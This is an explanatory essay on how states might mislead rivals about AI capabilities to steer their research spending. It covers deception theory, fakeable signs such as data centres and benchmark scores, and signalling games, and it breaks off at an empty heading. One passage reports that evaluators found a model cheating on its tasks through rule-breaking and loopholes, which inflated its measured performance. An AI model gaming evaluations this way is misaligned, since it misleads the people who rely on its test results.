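# Misleading Signals About AI Capabilities and Rival States' Research Spending

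## What a misleading capability signal is and what it would have to achieve

A misleading capability signal is something a state does, publishes or allows others to see that gives a rival a false picture of what the state can do. Governments and companies decide what to build in artificial intelligence (AI) partly by watching their competitors, so such a signal could in principle change how a rival spends its research money. Suppose that Country A has spent two years training AI models inside elaborate simulated worlds, using a great deal of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), and has found that the models learn little of use. Country A keeps the programme and its data centre running anyway, lets one flattering result appear in a journal and allows a senior official to hint at more. Analysts in Country B conclude that the method works, and Country B puts several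 billion dollars into copying it and reassigns a few hundred researchers from projects that were going well.

Both countries are imaginary. A search of published work found no confirmed case of a state deceiving another about AI in order to redirect its research spending. This absence is hard to interpret because states do not often admit to deception. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the US Central Intelligence Agency, note that the United States and Britain had released their files on deception in the Second World War only in the previous few years. But the lack of a confirmed case is not evidence that a hidden one exists.

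### Hiding and showing

A signal is anything a rival can observe and take as information about a state's capabilities, whether or not anyone meant the rival to see it. A published paper, a new power line to a data centre and a chief scientist's resignation are all signals. Deception means deliberately causing a rival to hold a false belief. Barton Whaley, a deception scholar whose scheme later writers still use, divided every deception into two parts. *The Art of Deception Revisited*, a survey of Western writing on the subject in Militaire Spectator, explains them as hiding and showing. The deceiver hides something real and shows something false. Country A hides its failed training runs and shows a busy data centre.

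A state can also practise denial, which means keeping true information from a rival without planting anything false. Country A would be doing this if it classified its results and left Country B to guess. Whaley treats hiding as half of deception, but denial deserves a separate name when the subject is research spending, because states keep secrets for many ordinary reasons and secrecy alone reveals little about what a state wants a rival to believe.

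Selective disclosure means choosing which real capabilities to reveal, when and how, to provoke or prevent a response. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a monograph from a Washington defence think tank, gives China as an example. The Chinese armed forces long concealed new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response, then began to display them, as when they paraded the DF-21D anti-ship missile in 2015. Such a parade need not mislead anyone. Mahnken also recommends hinting at capabilities that do not exist, which is deception.

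Accurate information can also mislead. Caddell (2004), in *Deception 101*, a primer for the US Army War College, distinguishes fabrication, which presents invented information as true, from manipulation, which presents accurate information in a way that creates a false impression. In his example, some carmakers during the fuel shortages of the 1970s advertised how far their inefficient cars could travel compared with smaller ones, without mentioning that the inefficient cars had much bigger tanks. An AI laboratory could similarly publish a model's best test score without mentioning that the model needed a hundred attempts to reach it.

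### Deception, salesmanship, error and rumour

Whaley also sorted mistaken beliefs by their origin. Some people mislead themselves because they refuse to see through an illusion or are unable to. Others get a false belief from someone else, which Whaley called deception if that party intended it and misrepresentation if not.

A false claim about a country's AI could arise in several ways. A government may have planted it to mislead a rival. A company may have exaggerated to win customers or investors, without considering how foreign governments would react. A laboratory may have misread its own results. Or the claim may be a rumour repeated by so many people that nobody can trace its origin.

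Outsiders often cannot tell which of these they are seeing, because the difference depends on what the speaker knew and wanted. Caddell's example is the "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead in missiles on which John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960. Kennedy's claim was disinformation if he knew the gap was imaginary and misinformation if he didn't. A false signal can also have more than one origin. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that he had a secret German map revealing Nazi designs on South America. British intelligence had forged the map to alarm Americans, and Caddell thinks it highly probable that Roosevelt knew this. If he did, he was deceiving his own public with a map the British had made to deceive the United States.

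The origins of an AI claim could be just as tangled. Daniel and Herbig found that businessmen and news reporters often played leading parts in past strategic deceptions, so a company's boast about AI might be part of a state's deception. A state might also leave a company's honest mistake uncorrected because the mistake suits it, which is closer to denial than to deception. The suspicion this creates makes true signals less credible too. In *Military Deception*, which is about the battlefield rather than research budgets, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI will make fakery so much easier that states earnestly trying to be open could still suspect each other of building high-tech Potemkin villages.

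### Too little, too much, or the wrong thing

A deceiver might want its rival to spend too little on research, spend too much, or spend on the wrong thing, and each aim requires the rival to hold a different false belief.

Country A can look weak to keep Country B's spending low. According to Mahnken, competitors who think that a capability does not exist, or is only a theoretical possibility, see no need to spend money on countering it soon. Country A could also make the goal look impossible, for instance by publishing discouraging results about a method that works. This tactic is useful in research because anyone who doubts a negative result has to repeat the experiment to check it. Its limit is that a laboratory in a third country may get the method to work and publish.

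To push Country B's spending up, Country A has to look strong or close to a breakthrough. Strategists call it cost imposition when an action makes a rival spend more on its response than the action cost. Mahnken suggests revealing that a capability is further along than competitors had imagined, and names autonomy as one of the fields where this might work. In AI, this aim can backfire because the rival keeps what it buys. A data centre that Country B builds in response to a capability Country A doesn't have can still train models, so a frightened rival that overspends may end up ahead.

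Diversion means getting Country B to shift money or people from a productive line of research to a less productive one. Ideally, the money or people go to a dead end, a technical path that absorbs money and yields little of use, such as Country A's simulated worlds. Mahnken thinks the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the armed services' laboratories probably have a stockpile of terminated projects that would work as bait. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on military deception, *JP 3-13.4 MILDEC*, already lists, among the uses of deception, causing an adversary to misallocate people and money.

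Diversion is also the hardest of these aims to achieve. Daniel and Herbig distinguish deceptions that mislead, by making one wrong answer attractive, from deceptions that confuse, by increasing the number of answers a target has to take seriously. They expect pure misdirection to be rare because prudent commanders prepare for more than one contingency, and they observe that a deception intended to mislead tends only to confuse when the target puts off choosing. A research ministry can hedge in the same way, giving the suspect method a tenth of its budget while it waits for better evidence. A confused rival may still delay or spread its money thinly, but this helps the deceiver much less than if the rival had committed its whole budget to a method that doesn't work.

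The aims can also interfere with one another. Country A may fake a breakthrough to lure Country B into funding one bad method, but Country B's leaders may conclude that AI in general matters more than they had thought. They would then increase the whole research budget, including funding for sound projects.

### From signal to benefit

Whatever the aim, the deception pays only if a chain of events holds from beginning to end:

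1. Country A sends the signal.
2. Someone working for Country B notices it.
3. Country B's analysts believe it.
4. The belief reaches the people who allocate money.
5. Those people change the allocation.
6. Country A is better off afterwards, once it has paid its own costs.

Military planners use a shorter version. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, they ask whether the target sees the deceptive event, whether it believes what it saw, and what it then does or doesn't do. The route through the target's organisation can be long. According to Daniel and colleagues, channel monitors pick up signals, analysts put them together, and gatekeepers decide what reaches the leaders, who are the real target. A signal may arrive intact and produce the intended reading. It may also arrive garbled, arrive intact but give analysts a different idea, be discarded, or never arrive.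 The Joint Chiefs call a pathway with filters a "complex conduit" and note that the filters can alter the content, add context or change the timing. A claim about an obscure training method would probably have to get past technical advisers and budget officials before it reached anyone who controls spending.

Both editions of the American doctrine measure a deception's success by the target's actions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require a deception to target a decision-maker who can take the desired action. Country A therefore gains little if a thousand engineers believe in its method but none of them controls a budget.

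The chance that all four steps succeed can easily be low even when each step is fairly likely to. If noticing, believing, passing on and reallocating each had a 70 percent chance, given success at the earlier steps, the money would move about 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These numbers are made up, and real steps would not all have the same probability.

Daniel and Herbig nevertheless conclude from history that deceptions almost always bring the deceiver some advantage. They reason that a target in a conflict is eager for clues and the deceiver is just as eager to supply them. It is doubtful how far this applies to research. Many of their cases come from the Second World War, where a false belief had to last for weeks. For example, the Allied pretence that the main landing was still to come at Calais kept powerful German forces there for six weeks after D-Day. A false belief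 about a research method would have to last for years, and Country B's scientists would be testing it every time they ran the method.

The sixth step is easy to forget. Daniel and Herbig say every deception has three goals: to change the target's belief, to change the target's action, and to benefit the deceiver. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. Country A's benefit has to outweigh the cost of keeping up the sham programme, any real technical knowledge Country B gains, and the damage if Country B finds out. Caddell adds that even successful deceptions do harm, because the press and a government's own citizens find it harder to believe a government that practises deception.

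The effect of a deception is also hard to prove. Daniel and Herbig think it is usually impossible to determine exactly how much a deception influenced a decision, and one of the hardest cases is a deception that reinforced what the target already believed. If Country B was already half inclined to try simulated worlds, historians may never be able to say what Country A's ruse achieved.

### Who decides where AI money goes

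In AI, many different people control the spending that steps four and five concern. Technology companies and private capital drive most of the American expansion, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, while federal agencies, including the armed forces, add contracts. Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that a stock market bubble makes up for what private investors would otherwise fail to invest. The American whose beliefs matter most to a deceiver may therefore be a chief executive or a fund manager. Such people mostly work without classified intelligence, and they want to know whether an investment will pay off, which is a different question from whether a rival will gain a military lead.

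The Chinese state has more say, but it acts through many bodies. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists four sources of money: companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, government budgets, the state-dominated banks, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* emphasises government guidance funds, which channel state capital towards industrial goals, and argues that the terms of state funding now have a disproportionate influence on what companies build. *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, says the recent growth in investment probably comes from large online commerce firms building data centres. The last two accounts can both be right if state money influences what the younger companies build while the largest companies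 follow their own plans.

Local governments also play a part. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, finds that the plan splits computing policy between national infrastructure planning, local government oversight and firms' adoption of cloud services. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, reject the usual picture of top-down control and describe a subtler, more collaborative approach at both central and local level.

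The Soviet Union, the target of American weapons demonstrations during the Cold War, was different because one state planned and funded the research, so a belief held by a fairly small number of officials could redirect research spending. Even so, Mahnken warns against treating any competitor as a single actor, since each is a collection of bureaucracies with their own preferences. He thinks the United States needed decades of concentrated effort to understand how Soviet leaders made decisions, and that it understands China today far less well.

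A state that wanted to mislead a rival about AI would therefore have to choose whom to fool. A false document passed to the rival's intelligence service might convince its defence ministry but never reach the companies that do much of the spending. A public claim would reach those companies, but also the deceiver's own companies and investors, who might believe it and put money into the same fruitless research.

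## Which signs of AI progress can be faked

Once a state has chosen whom to fool, it needs a sign of progress to fake, ideally one that is cheap to falsify and slow to check. Nobody has measured most of these costs and delays for AI, so the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Sign | How a rival observes it | Cost of faking or hiding it | Time until a check exposes a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
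| Data centres and power supply | Satellite images, building permits, grid connections | Very high to fake, and large sites are hard to hide | Weeks for an empty site, much longer for a working site that achieves little |
| Chip purchases and production | Company accounts, trade data, supplies of key parts | Low for an announcement, high for working chips. Smuggling and renting abroad hide some use | Months |
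| Released models | Anyone can download or query them | Close to impossible to fake. Holding a model back costs lost sales and users | Days to weeks |
| Benchmark scores | Company reports and public leaderboards | Low, because the developer picks the tests and the set-up | Days to weeks for a released model, no limit for an unreleased one |
| Papers | Journals and online archives | Low | Weeks if the experiment is small, perhaps years if it needs a giant training run |
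| Stated training costs | Interviews, papers, company accounts | Very low | Months, and then only in part |
| Hiring | Job adverts, staff profiles, authors' affiliations | Low for adverts, high for well-known researchers | Months |
| Internal documents | Theft, interception, leaks | Low to forge one, higher to make it agree with everything else the rival knows | Unpredictable |

### Why a large data centre is hard to hide

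Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre without its owner's help. The research institute Epoch AI ranks sites by the electrical power their computing hardware can draw. In November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

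Sites of this size need a lot of cooling equipment, which is visible from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They count and measure the fans to calculate how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Cleanview, which traced the power equipment at individual projects, found that air quality permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases omit.

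These estimates show roughly how large a site is, but they are too imprecise to rank sites reliably. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Abilene could actually be larger than New Carlisle.

Faking such a site is expensive. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of capacity costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. If Country A built everything except the computers, it would still pay the $12 billion. It might save money by building only the parts that satellites can see, which analysts sometimes misread. When Epoch AI applied its model for one type of cooling to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that used another, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A convincing decoy would therefore need a building,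 cooling units, generators and a substation that were consistent with one another. It would also need to give off heat, since analysts sometimes use thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running.

AI computing sites are easier to hide than to fake, at least when they are small. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, but Epoch AI also has trouble finding sites below 100 MW. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and many places publish no permits online. A state could spread its chips over many such sites, though this would probably make it harder to use them together on one model. Gigawatt sites can't be hidden this way, because even the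 fastest take many months to build, and free satellite images show the land being cleared and the roofs going on.

### What a satellite cannot see

Even when accurately estimated, a data centre's power is a weak guide to its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of Huawei's data centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Huawei site has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, presumably because its chips do less computation per unit of electricity. National electricity figures are an even weaker guide. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power cannot make up for a lack of chips.

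Chips are harder to count than buildings, but advanced chips need scarce parts, so analysts can estimate the most a country could produce and doubt any claim above that. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of every leading AI chip. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much as Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, finds that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

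These ceilings apply to chips made in China, but Chinese companies also use chips made elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented compute to Chinese firms. A chip's specifications can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up on paper but depends on unstable, poorly documented software.

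Outsiders also cannot see what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without a "know your customer" scheme or similar measure. The same problem applies to American labs. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their compute. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, fell from 67 percent of the total in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent. A satellite image would not have shown this shift, even though it changed how the two companies used most of their compute.

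Better software is just as invisible. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, without any new chips, when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

The imaginary Country A from earlier could exploit this. Country B's analysts could measure Country A's data centre to within a few percent and still not know that the models trained there had learned almost nothing.

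### Papers, costs, staff and leaked documents

To find out what is happening inside Country A, Country B might read its publications. A false or flattering paper is easy to write, and how soon anyone exposes it depends mainly on the size of the experiment. If the paper claims a benefit on a small model, a university group can test it in weeks. If the claimed benefit appears only in a giant training run, few laboratories can check it, and checking costs them nearly as much as adopting the method. A deceiver would therefore do best to make the second kind of claim.

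Stated training costs are even easier to falsify. An outsider can estimate the cost of a final training run from the size of the model and the amount of data, but cannot see what the company spent on earlier failed experiments or paid for its chips. The dispute over what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent on its models is the best-known example.

Hiring is easy to observe but can be misleading. Qian complains that commentators treat a few prominent returnees, such as Moonshot AI's chief executive Yang Zhilin, as proof that Chinese researchers are leaving America. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A government that wanted to suggest a brain drain could publicise the other 13 without saying anything untrue. Headcount is also a poor guide to AI capability. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff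 at the end of 2025, but the gap in quality between their models was not as large.

Stolen or leaked documents are attractive as evidence because they apparently weren't meant for outsiders. They can also be checked if they are specific enough. In 2026 a transcript leaked in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's computing resources and Huawei's hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared its technical claims with public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. Precise figures make a forged document more persuasive, but they also give the rival more to test. Such checks can catch an impossible number, but a false number that is plausible would pass them.

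### True scores that mislead

A developer can mislead with real benchmark scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The model received both scores on the same day, 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one called the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

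Both scores are genuine. The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, while the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with tools that suit it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9 percent, earned with the adapter, circulated next to the 7.8 percent that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had earned on the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. A rival's analyst who relied on the news would have seen a thirteenfold jump between the two models. On the same harness the jump was eightfold, which is still large.

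Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole. Under that rule the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, but counting the cheating as success raised it to more than 270 hours.

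METR also tried discarding the attempts that involved cheating. R&D World reports that this gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Someone could still quote the 270 hours to make American AI look terrifying, or the 11.3 hours to make it look ordinary, and either would be manipulation in Caddell's sense.

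Comparisons between countries also leave room to choose among measures. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. In November, after new American releases and a change in scoring, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best American model scored 65. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months. The percentages look small partly because the leading models all score near the top on older tests, where even a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points.

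A ranking can also mislead once it is out of date. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by September because other companies had released newer models. A budget official who had seen only the July ranking would have overestimated China's position.

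### What government testers found

Released models are the hardest sign of progress to fake because others can run them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test Chinese models and publish their findings. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's first public overview of its testing is meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". Most of the Chinese models tested are open-weight, so anyone can download them. CAISI runs them on its own servers, so the developer cannot substitute a better model during the test.

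In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On the software engineering and cyber benchmarks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's models.

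By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The six-month difference came largely from the choice of tests, not from invented scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI also confirmed one of V4 Pro's selling points, finding it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

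Z.ai, another Chinese developer, placed its GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out in June, but that overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond, at about 91 percent each, but scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

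Neither case is evidence that a state deceived anyone. Companies everywhere advertise their best results, and an unpublished test may measure skills that the developer's chosen tests leave out. But in both cases the developers' own figures made their models look several months more advanced than CAISI's tests did, which gives a rival a rough idea of how much to discount such figures.

British results on cyber skills point the same way. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the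 most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. A rival would still have been wrong to dismiss Kimi K3, because it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers have their own interests. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and thanked President Trump. A test by one side's government is itself a signal, and Chinese officials have little reason to take it on trust. Some details suggest that CAISI and UK AISI tried to be fair. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results. It also tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI says that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. But nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench results by repeating the test, because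 the questions are kept secret to stop developers from training on them.

### Boasting and hiding

Testing catches exaggeration much better than concealment. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a faster schedule, with official security assessments within 72 hours of a major release. But however fast testers work, a released model shows them only the minimum its developer can do, because the developer may be keeping something better private. Companies give up revenue and users when they do this, but military laboratories don't.

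Lack of access also makes boasts hard to check. A state can claim that a secret model has made a breakthrough, and can reasonably refuse to let anyone run it because it is secret. A rival can instead ask for something the model produced, such as a mathematical proof or a new drug, and check that. But even a correct proof would not show whether the model found it alone or with the help of many mathematicians.

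A released model can also be as good as it looks and still mislead a rival about its developers' research. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny this, according to Tom's Hardware. If the agencies are right, the Chinese models' scores partly reflect American research, and an American official who judged Chinese research by those scores would overestimate it.

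Silence from a laboratory is the most ambiguous sign. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A laboratory hiding a breakthrough would also publish nothing for a while, and outsiders could not tell the two situations apart.

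## How a rival decides whether to believe a signal

A rival has to interpret ambiguous signs, such as a laboratory's silence. Economists have worked out how a careful observer should do this when the other side may be lying. Psychologists and historians have studied how intelligence analysts do it in practice, which is often quite different.

### Free statements from an opponent

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. Suppose an official in Country A announces that training models inside simulated worlds works very well. If Country B believed such announcements and spent money on the method, Country A would make them even when the method had failed, so Country B would learn nothing from them. Country B can't assume the opposite either, because Country A would notice and start announcing failures. The only stable outcome is that Country B ignores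 the announcement and keeps its earlier opinion.

Game theorists use "babbling" for the outcome in which signals carry no information and the rival ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that babbling is always possible when talk has no direct effect on either side's payoff. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every stable outcome leaves both sides as well off as babbling would.

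Even a statement that takes no money or effort to make can carry information when the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver. Under the model's assumptions, the sender never gives the exact truth, only a range that contains it, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

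An example adapted from Wolitzky, with dollar amounts added, shows why a ministry can't trust exact figures from a company that wants it to overspend. A research method deserves $0, $4 billion, $8 billion or $12 billion, and only the company knows which. The company always wants the ministry to spend $3 billion more than the method deserves. If the method deserves nothing, the company wants $3 billion, so it does better by claiming $4 billion than by telling the truth. The ministry may still be able to trust a vague report that the method deserves "a little" or "a lot", depending on how likely each of the four amounts was to begin with.

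When Country B's own AI companies warn about Country A, they want their government to respond to real threats, but they would also like a bigger budget. A ministry could reasonably believe them that Country A is close behind but doubt their claim that it is exactly four months behind.

In practice, people do act on signals that an enemy could send with little effort. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford 2019) illustrates this with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee along an easy main road or the much rougher Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on Huarong Road and lights campfires. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and walks into the ambush. Kongming's signal was true, and it worked because Cao Cao expected a lie. Sobel notes in a later paper that deception does not require lying and that lies do not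 always deceive.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such cases by dropping the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly. Some people take messages literally and others automatically assume the opposite, so a clever sender can exploit either habit. In some versions of his model only these receivers fall for the lie, while in others a fully rational receiver sometimes does too.

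### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that is harder or more expensive for a state without the capability than for one with it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not falsify. A minister's hint about a secret model is close to cheap talk, and a model that anyone can download is close to verifiable information. A scientific paper is somewhere between them, because faking one takes some work and puts its authors' reputations at risk.

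A signal can be expensive and still mislead. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) studied attackers who spend real resources on misdirection. If their model were applied to research, Country A would divide its money between a good method and a decoy. Country B would get an imperfect indication of which programme is larger, then divide its own money.

Country B can't safely ignore what it sees. If it did, Country A would have no reason to spend much on the decoy. The larger programme would then usually be the good one, and Country B would do better to use what it sees. Suppose the chance of Country B's analysts picking out a programme equals that programme's share of Country A's spending, and 70 percent goes to the good method. The analysts will be right seven times out of ten, so they should give some weight to what they see, even though the decoy will mislead them the other three times.

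Hendricks and McAfee found that the best feint depends on how clearly the rival can see what the deceiver is doing. When the view is poor, the deceiver puts most of its resources into its real aim and a little into the feint. When the view is good, a small feint does not fool the rival, so the deceiver switches unpredictably between putting everything into its real aim and putting more than half into the feint. Once the view is good, improving it further helps the deceiver, because the rival is more certain to notice the feint. Better satellite coverage of data centres could in principle help a deceiver in this way.

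Companies have used feints of this kind. In the late 1870s a group of Pennsylvania oil producers commissioned fake surveys to hide the route of a pipeline from Standard Oil, and opened the pipeline in May 1879. Hendricks and McAfee also cite work by Langinier on drug companies that patent "dead-end" products to misdirect competitors' research spending, which is very close to what Country A has in mind. However, their model covers a single decision and doesn't account for how a state that puts half its research money into a decoy falls further behind every year it keeps the decoy going.

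Mixing true and false reports can sway even a rational observer. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model, Wolitzky explains, the sender commits in advance to a rule about what to disclose. Suppose Country B thinks a typical new method has a 20 percent chance of working and will fund one only if that chance reaches 50 percent. Country A commits to a testing programme that reports success for every method that works and for a quarter of those that don't. Out of 100 methods, the 20 that work get good reports, and so do 20 of the 80 that don't. A method with a good report therefore has a 50 percent chance of working. Country B reasons correctly and funds all 40, though half of them don't work.

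Country A would have difficulty keeping the commitment because, once Country B trusts its reports, Country A would gain by reporting every failure as a success, and Country B knows this. A largely honest scientific literature might solve the problem, since most authors have their own reasons to report accurately. A state that slipped a few false papers into that literature could benefit from the accuracy of the rest.

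Exaggeration is less effective when the rival can predict it. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, assume that the sender loses more from a lie the further it departs from the truth. Under the same assumption, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, found that over most of the scale the sender exaggerates and the receiver correctly infers the truth. The receiver cannot do this near the top, where the sender cannot claim more than the maximum. A rival might work out that a laboratory claiming 50 has a true score of 40, but if laboratories with true scores of 88 and 95 both claim 100, the rival cannot tell them apart.

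The receiver can work out the truth from a signal only if it knows how much the sender wants to exaggerate and what the sender would lose by lying. Country B would have to guess both, and it might not even know whether Country A wanted to look strong or weak.

### A report and a missing power station

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should change someone's belief in a claim. The change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

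Suppose Country B's analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that Country A has made a breakthrough, and then they receive a report of one. They estimate that such a report would appear 60 percent of the time if the breakthrough were real. If it weren't, boasts, errors and planted stories would still produce a report 30 percent of the time. They also expect a real breakthrough to lead to a rapid build-up of electrical power, so they check satellite images. They would see no build-up 20 percent of the time if the breakthrough were real and 80 percent if it weren't. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 similar situations.

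| What the analysts have seen | Breakthrough is real | No breakthrough | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A report | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| A report, but no power build-up | 24 | 192 | 11% |
| A report and a power build-up | 96 | 48 | 67% |

The report alone raises the analysts' belief that the breakthrough is real to one third. The missing build-up then reduces it to about 11 percent, lower than before the report arrived. To convince Country B that the breakthrough was probably real, Country A would have to fake the build-up as well as the report.

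The result depends heavily on the estimates behind it. If the breakthrough were a better training method that needed no extra power, the lack of a build-up would not be evidence either way, and the analysts should keep their estimate at one third. The calculation also assumes that the report and the build-up are independent evidence. If Country A arranges a fake build-up whenever it plants a report, seeing both should raise Country B's confidence much less than the table shows.

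### How analysts depart from the calculation

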